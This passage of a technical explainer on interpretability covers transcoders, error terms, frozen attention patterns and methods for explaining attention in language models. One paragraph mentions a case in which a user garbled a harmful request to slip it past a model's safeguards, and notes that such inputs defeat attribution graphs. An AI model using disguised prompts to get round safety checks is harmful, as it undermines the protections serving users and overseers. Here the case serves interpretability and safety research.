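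The gradients would then adjust all the transcoders together. Output agreement should improve, because the training optimises it, but the features at each layer would not have to reproduce that layer's MLP output. For example, if two MLPs add 3 and 5 to a logit, features that add 7 and 1 give the same total. A per-layer loss would be (7 − 3)² + (1 − 5)² = 32, and minimising it would push the features back towards adding 3 and 5.

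Ameisen and colleagues chose to reconstruct the activations at every layer instead of only the final output. They hope this makes the replacement less likely to learn different mechanisms from the original model, though they say it gives no guarantee. Per-layer targets rule out some wrong solutions, like the 7 and 1 above, but many different computations can produce the same output at a single layer.

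A compromise would keep per-layer targets but take the transcoders' inputs from the replacement run. Researchers would then have to choose between two targets:

- **MLP(x̃)** is the output that the original layer would produce for the altered input. With this target, the transcoder learns to imitate its layer on a wider range of inputs. Its imitation error falls, but errors from earlier layers remain.
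- **MLP(x)** is the layer's output in the original run. With this target, the transcoder also learns to cancel earlier errors. Agreement might improve more, but some features would then do a job that no part of the original does, because the original has no transcoder errors to cancel.

A more drastic option is to train the language model alongside the transcoders, so that its MLPs become easier to imitate. The replacement might fit very well, but it would explain a new model rather than the one researchers set out to understand.

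*DifFRACT* and Ameisen et al. both trained on the outputs of MLP layers, so their results can't be used to estimate how much end-to-end training would improve accuracy or reduce faithfulness.

### Comparing results from different studies

Other studies report agreement figures well above 50 per cent. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a CLT for GPT-2 small with about 590,000 features in total and ReLU as the threshold function. Goodfire trained it on 100 million tokens and reports a token accuracy of 59 per cent, which the company calls consistent with Anthropic's results. The results are only roughly comparable, because "token accuracy" could mean agreement with the original model or with the real next token, and the figure would depend on whether Goodfire filtered its prompts as Anthropic did.

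Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report a much higher figure in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*. They studied language models that store facts about their users between conversations, tracing how the models write new facts to memory, manage existing ones, and read from memory to answer questions. They used PLTs with 163,840 features per layer for four sizes of the open model Qwen-3. To check the PLTs, they compared each replacement model with its original on 50 prompts for each of the three tasks.

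The top tokens matched on 148 of 150 prompts (98.7 per cent) for both the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, and the largest, with 14 billion. For each of the two models in between, they matched on 146 of 150 (97.3 per cent). The average KL divergence, calculated over the top 100 tokens, was between 0.0004 and 0.0026.

It is unclear from the description of this test whether the replacement models included error terms or frozen attention patterns. The local replacement models that Mao and colleagues use to trace circuits have both. With error terms, even a very poor transcoder would match the original model, apart from rounding errors. Error terms could therefore explain such tiny KL divergences, but so could accurate transcoders on predictable prompts. The prompts here are quite restrictive, since each one stops partway through a fixed data format. In the managing task, the next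 token should begin one of four commands: ADD, UPDATE, DELETE or NONE.

The missing detail, whether the test included error terms, affects one of the study's main arguments. In the 0.6B model, Mao and colleagues found that removing the top features for writing and reading had no detectable effect beyond that of removing random features. They argue that the 98.7 per cent match rules out poor transcoders as the reason. If the test included error terms, the match does not rule them out, because poor transcoders would have passed too. If it did not, the argument is stronger, although matching outputs still do not prove that the transcoders found the right features.

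*DifFRACT* describes its set-up more clearly. Its full replacement model has no error terms, and attention and normalisation run as usual. The image generator, FLUX.1[schnell], has 57 blocks, each roughly equivalent to a layer. The first 19 process text and image separately, with one MLP for each, and the researchers replaced both MLPs in 16 of these blocks. The other 41 blocks kept their original MLPs, so "all 32 MLPs" means all the MLPs the study targeted, not every MLP in the model.

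The model makes an image in four steps, starting from noise, and each step runs through all 57 blocks. Errors can therefore compound from step to step as well as from block to block. On 512 prompts, the researchers compared the original model's final latents with the replacement's. These latents are lists of numbers that a separate decoder turns into images. The average cosine similarity was 0.784, and the mean squared error was 0.479.

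A cosine of 0.784 allows large differences. For two vectors of equal length, the squared distance between them is 2(1 − 0.784), or 43 per cent, of either vector's squared length. In the sample images, the composition, the position of objects and the style survived, while textures, small objects and sharp edges changed. The cosine is hard to judge without a baseline, such as the similarity between images that the original model makes from the same noise but different prompts. With error terms and frozen quantities added at a single step, the average cosine was at least 0.985, so rounding is not the cause of the gap.

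The table puts these results next to Anthropic's.

| Source | Model | What the transcoders replace | Test prompts | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues | 18-layer language model | All 17 MLPs, no error terms | Correct predictions with under 80% confidence | 50% top-token match |
| Goodfire | GPT-2 small | MLPs in all 12 layers | Not specified with the result | 59% token accuracy |
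| Mao and colleagues | Qwen-3 0.6B | MLPs in all 28 layers, use of error terms unclear | 150 prompts for memory tasks | 98.7% top-token match |
| *DifFRACT* | FLUX.1[schnell] | 32 MLPs in 16 of 57 blocks, no error terms | 512 image prompts | 0.784 cosine similarity |

These numbers cannot be ranked against each other. A cosine between latents cannot be converted into a rate of matching tokens, because an image has no single top answer that a small error could change. The two top-token results share a measure, but Anthropic removed the most confident predictions, while Mao and colleagues tested short, highly structured answers. Even a clear account of the error terms would not remove that difference. The 98.7 per cent could come from better transcoders, easier prompts or error terms, and the published figures are not enough to separate these explanations.

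A fair comparison between two sets of transcoders would use the same original model and the same unfiltered text. Researchers would replace the same layers, add no error terms, and let attention respond to the altered residual stream. They could then report KL divergence at every token and top-token agreement at different levels of prediction confidence. These measurements would still test each prediction separately, with real text as the context. If the replacement model generated its own text, a wrong token would become part of the input for every later prediction.

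## Error terms that restore the exact output

When a full replacement model predicts a different token from the original, its features can't explain the original's answer. To explain a particular answer, researchers therefore calculate the error in the transcoders' output on that prompt and add it back.

### Building the correction

The correction starts from a run of the original model. Let x(ℓ, t) and y(ℓ, t) be the MLP's input and output vectors at layer ℓ and token t in that run.

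1. Run the original model on the prompt and record x(ℓ, t) and y(ℓ, t) at every layer and token.
2. Run the transcoders on the recorded inputs to get the reconstructions ŷ(ℓ, t).
3. Calculate the error terms, e(ℓ, t) = y(ℓ, t) − ŷ(ℓ, t).
4. Run the replacement model on the same prompt, adding e(ℓ, t) to the reconstruction at each layer and token.

Each error term is a fixed vector, so it stays the same in step 4 even if someone changes a feature partway through the run. For Llama 3.2 1B, a 20-token prompt has 320 error terms containing 655,360 numbers in total.

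Even a small change to the prompt requires new error terms, because a local replacement model preserves the original model's MLP outputs. Goodfire built a graph for the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" and then ran local replacement models on about 100 versions with different years, each with its own error terms.

Error terms restore the original model's mistakes as well as its right answers. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) tested whether Qwen-3 models choose "a" or "an" by planning the noun that follows. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the natural continuation is "an accountant", so the right choice is "an". The two smallest models always chose "a". Hanna and Ameisen traced a separate circuit for every example, including the failures. With error terms, a wrong "a" must come from the original model, whereas in a full replacement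 model it could also come from the transcoders.

### Why the match is exact

One can prove the match layer by layer, showing that the residual stream entering each layer is the same in both runs at every token.

This is true at the first layer, because both runs start from the same token vectors. Now suppose it is true at layer ℓ. The attention layer computes its output from the streams at the current token and earlier ones, so equal streams give equal outputs. (This holds whether the replacement recomputes the attention patterns or copies them from the original run, as local replacement models do.) The transcoder then reads x(ℓ, t), exactly as in step 2, and returns the same reconstruction. With the error term added, the layer contributes

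ŷ(ℓ, t) + e(ℓ, t) = ŷ(ℓ, t) + y(ℓ, t) − ŷ(ℓ, t) = y(ℓ, t)

which is the original MLP's output. The streams entering layer ℓ + 1 are therefore equal too. By induction the two runs agree at every layer, and so do the logits. With a CLT, the reconstruction at layer ℓ also depends on features at earlier layers, but those features read streams that the proof has already shown to be equal.

An exact output on the prompt is no evidence that the transcoder is good, because the proof doesn't assume that ŷ is close to y. With the error term added, a transcoder that always returned zero would also reproduce the output exactly. So would a trained transcoder with shuffled decoder vectors, where the Texas feature wrote the vector for Polish surnames.

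Comparing the restored output with the model's output is still a useful check on the software, because a mismatch beyond rounding error means the two runs differ somewhere they shouldn't. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) reports a patched run whose output measure differed from the model's by 0.0013, above the limit of 0.001. The patched run computed the softmax in double precision, whereas the model used single precision.

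To judge the transcoders by their predictions, researchers have to run the full replacement model without error terms. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) similarly distinguishes "reconstruction", how well a transcoder approximates the MLP's output, from "replacement", how well the whole replacement model approximates the original. The paper prioritises replacement because a replacement model should be able to explain behaviour on its own. A model that needs error terms to reach the right answer does not meet that standard.

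Error terms help with tracing because they stop errors from compounding. Features in the corrected model read the original model's residual stream, so their activations describe that model's actual state. Each error also stays at the layer and token where it arose, so researchers can see where the transcoders failed.

### A scalar example

An example with one input number shows what the correction leaves out. Suppose the true MLP computes 2x² and the transcoder computes 1.7x. On the prompt, x = 1, so the MLP returns 2 and the transcoder returns 1.7. The error term is 0.3, and the corrected replacement computes 1.7x + 0.3.

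| x | Original (2x²) | Transcoder alone (1.7x) | With error term (1.7x + 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.28 | 1.36 | 1.66 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.7 | 2 |
| 1.2 | 2.88 | 2.04 | 2.34 |

The outputs agree at x = 1. At x = 1.2, the corrected replacement is 0.54 too low, because the original's output has risen by 0.88 and the replacement's by only 0.34. At x = 0.8, the error term makes the replacement worse, because the transcoder's output is 0.08 too high without it and 0.38 too high with it.

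Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function near a chosen point and diverges from it further away. The comparison is slightly generous, because even a first-order Taylor approximation matches both the function's value and its slope at that point. The error term guarantees only the value, and the slope is whatever the transcoder learned. For 2x² at x = 1, the first-order Taylor approximation is 2 + 4(x − 1), which at x = 1.2 gives 2.8, only 0.08 too low. The corrected replacement is 2 + 1.7(x − 1), so its slope is 1.7 instead of 4.

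The same is true of a real MLP layer. If its input changes from x to x + δ, the gap between the original's output and the corrected replacement's is

[MLP(x + δ) − TC(x + δ)] − [MLP(x) − TC(x)]

The left bracket is the transcoder's error on the new input, and the right bracket is the recorded error term. The corrected replacement therefore responds correctly to a change only if the transcoder's error stays the same. SAEs have the same problem. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, reusing the error from before an intervention left the output wrong even when the later features had exactly the right activations.

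### Error nodes as dead ends

Researchers use the local replacement model to draw an attribution graph for a single prompt. The graph has a node for each token, active feature, error term and output logit, and its arrows show the linear effects of nodes on one another. The arrows into a feature show how much each earlier node contributes to that feature's pre-activation.

Suppose a feature for saying "Austin" has a pre-activation of 5. A Texas feature contributes 3, the token "capital" contributes 0.5, and an error node contributes 1.5. A researcher can trace the 3 back to the Texas feature and then to whatever activated it, such as a Dallas feature, but can't trace the 1.5 past the error node, because an error node has no incoming arrows.

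Error nodes lack inputs only because researchers treat the error term as a constant when they build the graph. In the original model, the MLP computes the missing part of its output from the residual stream, just like the rest, so that part also depends on earlier layers and tokens, which the graph doesn't show.

Error nodes are also hard to interpret. Researchers name a feature by looking at many texts that activate it, but an error term is specific to one layer and token in a single prompt. Researchers can see which later features and output tokens an error node promotes, but these effects may come from several things at once, because each layer has only one error node per token and it contains everything the transcoder missed there.

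In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, a model refused a harmful request that the user had garbled to disguise it. Features related to refusal were active at the start of the model's reply, but almost all the nodes on the garbled tokens were error nodes. The researchers therefore couldn't trace what had activated the refusal features, even though the local replacement model reproduced the refusal exactly.

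Ameisen and colleagues suggest that the transcoder did badly because the prompt was so unlike ordinary text. If they are right, error nodes will be especially common on the strange inputs that people use to get around a model's safeguards, which safety researchers have good reason to study. In their other examples, they found interesting mechanisms despite the error nodes, although they describe the resulting circuits as partial.

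### What the errors contain

Whether better transcoders could remove the errors depends on what the errors contain. Ameisen and colleagues call the unexplained part of the model "dark matter" and attribute it partly to transcoders that are too small to have a feature for every concept the model represents. Some of it might also be noise, or concepts that no single direction can represent.

The most detailed evidence comes from SAEs. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) tested how much of an SAE's error a linear map could predict from the original activation vector. If an SAE has no feature for Polish surnames, for example, its error should contain the surname direction whenever a surname appears. A linear map can roughly recover that direction's contribution if the other active directions are nearly perpendicular to it. A large predictable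 share of the error would therefore suggest that the SAE is missing many features.

They used SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each SAE, they fitted the map on 150,000 activation vectors and tested it on another 97,000. The map predicted between 15 and 72 per cent of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE, and they give the typical share as about half.

Engels and colleagues call the remainder nonlinear error. With L0 held fixed, it stayed roughly constant in the middle layers of the two Gemma models as the number of features grew, and fell somewhat in other layers. It also fell when more features were active per token. The predictable part shrank as the SAEs grew, as one would expect if it consisted of features that a larger SAE can learn.

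This could matter for how CLTs scale. Earlier work cited by Engels and colleagues found that SAE error approaches a floor above zero as the number of features increases. The power laws that ByteDance fitted to its CLTs have no floor, but a fourfold range of sizes is probably too narrow to reveal one. If CLTs have a floor too, adding features without letting more of them be active might never halve the error.

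Tokens that are difficult for small SAEs tend to be difficult for large ones too. Engels and colleagues could predict much of how a large SAE's error varies across tokens by rescaling the error of a smaller SAE. A larger dictionary may therefore help least on the tokens with the largest errors.

To test whether the two kinds of error differ, Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each. Both errors came from one SAE for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, where they were about equally large. The SAE trained on the nonlinear error left 59 per cent of the variance unexplained, compared with 54 per cent for the one trained on the linear error. Its features were also about 5 percentage points less interpretable on an automated test. These differences are small. The linear error is probably not just a collection of missing features, since more than half of its variance also remained unexplained.

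Later layers seem to use both the linear and nonlinear parts of an SAE's error. Engels and colleagues ran the language model with the SAE's reconstruction and restored one part of the error at a time. Restoring each part reduced the model's prediction loss roughly in proportion to the part's size. Restoring meaningless noise could also reduce the loss, though, because removing it could disturb layers that normally receive it.

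Concepts that need more than one dimension could explain some of the stubborn error. The time of day, for example, fits naturally on a circle, with 23:00 next to midnight. Four features pointing up, down, left and right can reconstruct any point on the circle exactly if two of them can be active at once. If only one can be active, the features have to divide the circle among themselves, and the points between their directions come out wrong. With n evenly spaced features, the average share of the variance left unexplained is

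1/2 − (n / 4π) sin(2π / n)

The error is 18 per cent for four features, 5 per cent for eight and 1.3 per cent for 16. It shrinks as features are added but never reaches zero, and each improvement uses features that could have represented something else.

*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) reports similar behaviour in small SAEs trained on points from a circle. The SAEs could slightly reduce their training loss by "tiling" the circle with more features, each active less often. The paper warns that SAEs might do this instead of learning rarer features. A larger dictionary could then describe common concepts in more detail and still leave rare ones in the error term.

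*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives that a missing feature can remain in the error once training has settled if it varies widely enough while the existing features are inactive. Otherwise, roughly speaking, changing an existing feature's activations would capture part of it and reduce the error. The paper also tests SAEs trained on web text on other datasets and finds signs of missing structure in computer code. The clearest came from features that responded to formatting or byte-level information in web text but to whitespace in code. This fits Ameisen and colleagues' explanation of the garbled request, since in both cases the text differed from what the features had learned to represent.

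Transcoder errors may differ in composition from SAE errors. Because a transcoder has to approximate a calculation, it can get the result wrong even when it has a feature for every relevant concept. If part of its error is a linear function of its input, a skip connection can remove that part, but this reduces coverage.

Error nodes might also be less of an obstacle if they could be traced back to earlier features. Engels and colleagues tried to predict the error of their layer-20 SAE from the outputs of SAEs on the components that feed into it, such as the preceding attention and MLP layers. Each of these earlier SAEs predicted between 6 and 10 per cent of the error. Such predictions could give error nodes some incoming arrows in a graph, but with these figures most of the error would still have no traceable source.

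## Frozen attention patterns and normalisation

Besides error terms, a local replacement model copies attention patterns and normalisation factors from the original run. Holding these constant makes one feature's direct effect on another linear, so researchers can calculate it exactly. But the resulting graph can't explain why the model attended to one token rather than another, which is the most important step on some prompts.

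### The two parts of an attention head

An attention head has two parts with separate weights. The query-key (QK) part determines how much the token at position q takes from each position k, which can be an earlier token or q itself. It first computes a score for each pair:

s(q, k) = x_qᵀ W_QK x_k

Here x_q and x_k are the normalised residual streams at the two positions, and W_QK is a matrix of learned weights. In many models, the score also depends on the distance between the tokens. A softmax over all the scores for q then gives the attention weights A(q, k).

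The output-value (OV) part determines what the head copies:

out(q) = Σ_k A(q, k) W_OV x_k

For example, in the prompt about Dallas and its state capital, the QK part of a head might give "Dallas" a high weight at the last token, and its OV part might copy the information that the state is Texas.

The OV part is linear for fixed attention weights, but the QK part is nonlinear because it multiplies one stream by another and applies a softmax to the results.

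### Why freezing makes effects linear

Normalisation is nonlinear too, because a feature that makes the stream larger also shrinks every other feature's contribution to the result.

To remove the nonlinearities in attention and normalisation, researchers record every attention weight and normalisation denominator in the original run and treat them as constants. Each head then multiplies its input by a fixed matrix and a fixed number, and normalisation divides by a fixed number. Since transcoder features also replace the MLPs, a feature's output can reach a later feature only through additions and fixed linear maps.

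Apart from constants, the pre-activation of a feature is therefore a sum with one term for each earlier feature, input token and error node. These terms are the edges of the attribution graph. The feature's activation is still nonlinear, because the threshold applies after the sum.

*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) made the same observation about models with both sparse autoencoders and transcoders inserted. Such a model is strictly linear with respect to the OV parts and the MLPs, so researchers can calculate a node's effect without a linear approximation. The calculation is exact for the frozen model, but how well it describes the original depends on how much the frozen quantities would have changed if they had not been frozen.

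### The edge formula

In an earlier section, the effect of feature i on a later feature j at the same token was zᵢ (dᵢ · eⱼ), where zᵢ is the activation of i, dᵢ its decoder vector and eⱼ the encoder vector of j. Ameisen and colleagues extend this to features at different tokens and to cross-layer transcoders (CLTs). In the notation used here, their formula is

A(i→j) = zᵢ Σ_ℓ eⱼᵀ J(ℓ) dᵢ(ℓ)

The vector dᵢ(ℓ) is what feature i writes to layer ℓ per unit of activation, and the sum runs from feature i's layer to the last layer before feature j's. J(ℓ) is a Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives that describes how adding a vector to the stream at feature i's token in layer ℓ changes the stream that feature j reads. With a per-layer transcoder, the sum has a single term.

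The Jacobian is calculated with "stopped gradients", which treat MLP outputs, attention patterns and normalisation denominators as constants and so exclude any effect that passes through them. Hanna and Ameisen do this in PyTorch by detaching these quantities while leaving the OV matrices attached. A single backward pass from a target then gives all the edges into it.

The amount of computation therefore grows in proportion to the number of active features. A graph with 1,760 of them needs about 1,760 backward passes, plus a few for the output tokens. To save time, Ameisen and colleagues sometimes start from the output and compute edges only for the features that influence it most.

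### An example with two tokens

Suppose a prompt has two tokens, "Dallas" and "capital", and the residual stream is two-dimensional. A Texas feature is active at "Dallas" with activation 4 and decoder vector (1, 0). A feature for saying "Austin" reads from the stream at "capital" with encoder vector (1, 2). One attention head connects them. Its OV matrix maps (1, 0) to (0, 5), and its attention weight from "capital" to "Dallas" is 0.75 on this prompt. The recorded normalisation denominators are 5 at "Dallas" and 2 at "capital".

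| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Texas feature writes to the stream at "Dallas" | 4 × (1, 0) | (4, 0) |
| Normalisation before the attention layer | (4, 0) / 5 | (0.8, 0) |
| OV matrix | 0.8 × (0, 5) | (0, 4) |
| Attention weight | 0.75 × (0, 4) | (0, 3) |
| Normalisation before the transcoder | (0, 3) / 2 | (0, 1.5) |
| Encoder of the "Austin" feature | (1, 2) · (0, 1.5) | 3 |

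The edge from the Texas feature to the "Austin" feature has a weight of 3. The middle four steps make up the Jacobian, which maps the decoder vector (1, 0) to (0, 0.375). The formula gives the same answer, 4 × (1, 2) · (0, 0.375) = 3.

If the Texas feature's activation fell from 4 to 2, its contribution in the frozen model would be 1.5. It could be different in the original model, where the denominator and the attention weight can also change. Suppose the rest of the stream at "Dallas" is (0, 3), and the denominator is the length of the whole vector. The stream would change from (4, 3) to (2, 3), and the denominator would fall from 5 to about 3.6. The smaller denominator alone would raise the contribution from 1.5 to 2.08. But the head may attend to "Dallas" partly because of the Texas feature. If the head's attention weight on "Dallas" also dropped to 0.5, the contribution would be 1.39.

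Ameisen and colleagues suspect that freezing the normalisation denominators is why the local replacement model often gets the size of an effect badly wrong when they perturb it, even where the direction is roughly right.

### What the graph leaves out

The example takes the attention weight of 0.75 as given, so an attribution graph shows information about Texas moving from "Dallas" to "capital" and its effect there, but not why the head moved it.

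Much of the model's computation goes into attention weights. In a model with 16 layers of 32 heads, a 20-token prompt has 16 × 32 × 210 = 107,520 of them, and the local replacement model copies them all without explaining them. The graph shows the transcoders' errors as nodes but has no nodes for these missing explanations. The weights are built into the edges, so a graph can look complete when it has skipped the important step.

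The full replacement model doesn't fill this gap, because it runs the attention layers with their original QK and OV weights. Even if a full replacement model matched the original model on every prompt, its features would explain only the MLP layers.

Sometimes the graph misses only a small part of the explanation. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", Anthropic's 18-layer model continues with "DAG". The graph shows clear paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to the features that produce the letters, but almost no influence from "National" on the output, although the model must take account of the N already in the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that "National" mainly affects where the heads attend, which their graph can't show.

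They also found many prompts on which the problem made their graphs "essentially useless", and describe two of them.

The first prompt is "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". This is induction, in which a model finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and repeats what came after it. Researchers had already explained induction in small attention-only models, where the heads responsible attend to "Sally" because it follows an earlier "Aunt". The attribution graph for Haiku, however, runs straight from "Sally" features at the earlier token to the output. It shows that the model output "Sally" because "Sally" was in the text, but it leaves out the second "Aunt", which is the reason the model copied that word.

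The other prompt is a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, with the options 1776, 1945 and 1865. Haiku correctly answers "B". In the graph, this answer comes from a feature active on the tokens after "(B)" and a direct path from the letter "B". The graph doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the correct year.

Ameisen and colleagues found three features that seem to mark the correct option in multiple-choice questions, and interventions showed that these features were crucial to the answer. The researchers guessed that the last token attends to the option that carries them, but they couldn't test this with their graphs. They also mentioned that the model might instead tag an option's letter and content, such as "B" and "1945", with a shared label and use that label to find the letter directly.

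These failures are harder to fix than a large error node. A bigger transcoder might shrink an error node, but no improvement to the transcoders would make these two graphs explain where the model attended.

### Explaining attention with pairs of features

Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, returned to both prompts with a method they call QK attribution. It uses the fact that the attention score is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in each of the two streams when the other stays fixed. If sparse autoencoders (SAEs) describe each stream as a sum of features, the score splits into contributions from pairs of features:

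s(q, k) = Σᵢ Σⱼ zᵢ zⱼ (vᵢᵀ W_QK vⱼ) + bias and error terms

Feature i is active at the attending token and feature j at the token it attends to, and vᵢ and vⱼ are their decoder vectors. If the activations are 2 and 3 and the product in brackets is 0.5, the pair adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the score. Researchers can rank the pairs by contribution and read the features' descriptions side by side.

To find which heads to examine, Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge. This is difficult in transcoder graphs because an edge can span many layers. In a model with eight heads per layer, two features at the same token and ten layers apart are connected by 9¹⁰ (about 3.5 billion) paths, since at each layer the information can pass through any head or none. The edge formula sums these paths without separating them. Kamath and colleagues therefore put an SAE on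 the residual stream at every layer and draw edges only between neighbouring layers, so that no path runs through more than one head.

Kamath and colleagues' method explains more of the attention, but to do so it gives up the replacement model, in which features replace the MLPs. Without transcoders, effects that pass through an MLP are nonlinear again, and the graph's estimates of them may hold only for the prompt in question. Kamath and colleagues also point out that an SAE's encoder, unlike a transcoder's, isn't part of any replacement model. They use it only to find out which features are active.

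On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the method recovers both steps of induction:

1. At the first "Sally", some heads attend to the preceding "Aunt". Their scores come mainly from features for first names at "Sally" interacting with features for titles that precede names at "Aunt". These heads copy information that activates a feature for the name of an aunt or uncle.
2. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend back to "Sally". They appear to combine a search for names in general with a search for the names of aunts and uncles.

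Kamath and colleagues tested the second step by suppressing the aunt-or-uncle features at "Sally", but only inside the QK calculation of the relevant heads. Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead. Because the suppression did not change what the heads would copy, this result is good evidence for the QK explanation.

The intervention had to cover between 3 and 10 per cent of the model's heads. When the researchers froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, fewer than half as many heads were enough. They suspect that when one head stops attending to "Sally", heads in later layers take over. A list of the heads that matter on the original run can therefore omit some that would matter after a change.

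For the multiple-choice question, the relevant heads generally tend to attend to correct answers, and do so more strongly when the context calls for a choice between options. Suppressing the "correct answer" features on option B and adding them to another option supported this account. These features seem to combine a feature for 1945 as the end of the war with features from the question, but the explanation is incomplete because error nodes hide the contributions from other tokens.

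Kamath and colleagues asked Haiku to confirm that bananas are yellow. They found no clear evidence for the mechanism they expected, in which the model works out the colour of a banana and then compares it with the colour in the question. One group of heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the two fit together, and another group does so when they clash. Similar features at "banana" supply the input in both cases, and the difference lies in which heads carry the information, so a graph with frozen attention would give little indication of why the answers differ. Adding a "red" feature and suppressing a "yellow" one on the attending side changed Haiku's answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seem to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

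### The limits of feature pairs

QK attribution explains a token's score, but the token's attention weight also depends on the other tokens' scores, because the softmax normalises across all of them. If "Sally" has a score of 3 and the only other token has a score of 1, "Sally" gets 88 per cent of the attention. If the other token's score rises to 3, the share for "Sally" falls to 50 per cent, although its own score has not changed. Kamath and colleagues can also calculate the other tokens' scores, but they have no automatic way to find which of those tokens matter.

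The number of feature pairs is another difficulty. With 100 active features at each token, a single attention score has 10,000 feature pairs, and each head has a score for every pair of tokens. The important pairs also don't always have a single simple explanation. When "Aunt Mary Sue" replaced "Aunt Sally", one interaction involved "Mary" and the token after it, and a separate one involved the names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues also left out the effect of word order, which must matter when a text mentions several aunts.

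All of this evidence comes from interventions on individual prompts, so we can't use it to estimate what share of a model's attention the method explains in general. Kamath and colleagues name heads for their role on the prompt they are studying, and don't expect those roles to hold across other texts. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) has since introduced an interactive tool for investigating individual heads, modelled on the displays researchers use to see which texts activate a feature.

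Other groups try to describe attention scores more compactly. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) look for small subspaces in which queries and keys align when a head attends strongly. These subspaces could replace thousands of feature pairs with a few components. In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) search for the low-dimensional signals between tokens that cause a head to attend. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) turns feature pairs into readable rules, for example that an earlier feature a followed by a current feature b makes some output feature more or less likely.

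A more radical approach changes the language model. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains GPT-2 further so that most of its attention weights become zero, then traces the sparse model with CLTs. Accounting for 90 per cent of an average edge took 16.1 times fewer token pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads than in ordinary GPT-2. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads were enough, compared with more than forty in the original. Computing a graph took several minutes instead of several hours.

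These large reductions are a good reason to train models this way if people want to understand them later. But the graphs describe the retrained model, so they don't show that the original GPT-2 finds opposites with the same five heads.

### Replacing attention with sparse parts

The more direct counterpart to a transcoder is a sparse replacement for the attention layer. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues describe several attempts at Anthropic to build one, and ask readers to treat the results like preliminary findings shared at a lab meeting.

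Their most ambitious design was an attention layer with many more heads than the original, trained to produce the same output from the same input. A penalty pushed each head towards simple QK and OV matrices, in the hope that each head would do one recognisable job. Some heads learned induction or specific word patterns, but the results were messy and the training was hard to improve. The team moved on to simpler experiments, though they still think the approach could work.

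One of those experiments was the multi-token transcoder, whose encoder computes features at one token. A learned mixture of the original heads' attention patterns carries these features to other tokens, where the decoder writes them out. Many of the 100,000 features that the team trained on an 18-layer model had clear attention patterns. One attended to surprising items, such as the few 2s in a long list of 1s.

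When Jermyn and colleagues restricted each feature to a single head, they usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same reconstruction error, and the features were harder to interpret. This suggests that attention has its own form of superposition, with a single behaviour spread across several heads. If so, explaining one head at a time, as QK attribution does, may split a simple behaviour into confusing fragments.

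Multi-token transcoders make the OV side more readable, but they take their attention patterns from the original model, so they can't explain them. The same is true of SAEs trained on the outputs of attention layers. Jermyn and colleagues added these SAEs to CLT graphs, which then showed the layer and token at which each attention step happened. They found this only moderately useful, because they could often have guessed the new features from the old graph.

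Work has begun on "QK diagonalization", a method for explaining attention patterns. It learns one set of features for the attending token and another for the token it attends to, and allows each feature to interact only with its partner in the other set. With 1,000 features in each set, that leaves 1,000 possible pairs instead of a million. Training compares the resulting attention pattern with the original head's, so the method's error can be measured.

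### Complete replacement models

Low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa, is closer to a working replacement. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) replaces an attention layer with a much larger set of very narrow heads, only K of which are active at each token. Each head h reads one direction vₕ, carries a single number and writes along one direction oₕ:

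zₕ(q) = Σ_k Aₕ(q, k) (vₕ · x_k)

out(q) = Σ zₕ(q) oₕ, over the K heads with the largest zₕ

An ordinary head can copy many kinds of information at once, whereas a Lorsa head copies only one kind. The numbers zₕ play the same role as feature activations in a transcoder. Since each is a weighted sum over tokens, a researcher can also see which tokens contributed to it. An SAE trained on the attention layer's output doesn't show which tokens contributed, because its input is only the finished sum.

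Lorsa simplifies the OV side much more than the QK side. Groups of Lorsa heads share QK weights, and each group closely resembles an ordinary attention head, except that what it copies is sparse. Explaining why a Lorsa head attends to a position therefore still requires breaking the attention score down into pairs of features.

A complete replacement model uses two kinds of sparse layer, transcoders in place of the MLPs and Lorsa in place of attention. The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University announced these models in February 2026, according to the project history in its *Llamascopium*. Neuronpedia's *Qwen3-1.7B* records that a set of Lorsa layers and transcoders for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, followed in April. The Lorsa layers' label, "16k-k64", indicates about 16,000 heads per layer, with 64 active per token.

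Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* describes how the graphs use a new type of node for Lorsa heads, so that a path from one token to another passes through a named unit instead of an unnamed edge. Selecting one of these nodes shows the features that contributed most to its attention, singly and in pairs. For a prompt like the one about Aunt Sally, a single graph would in principle show both the copying of "Sally" and the reason for attending to it.

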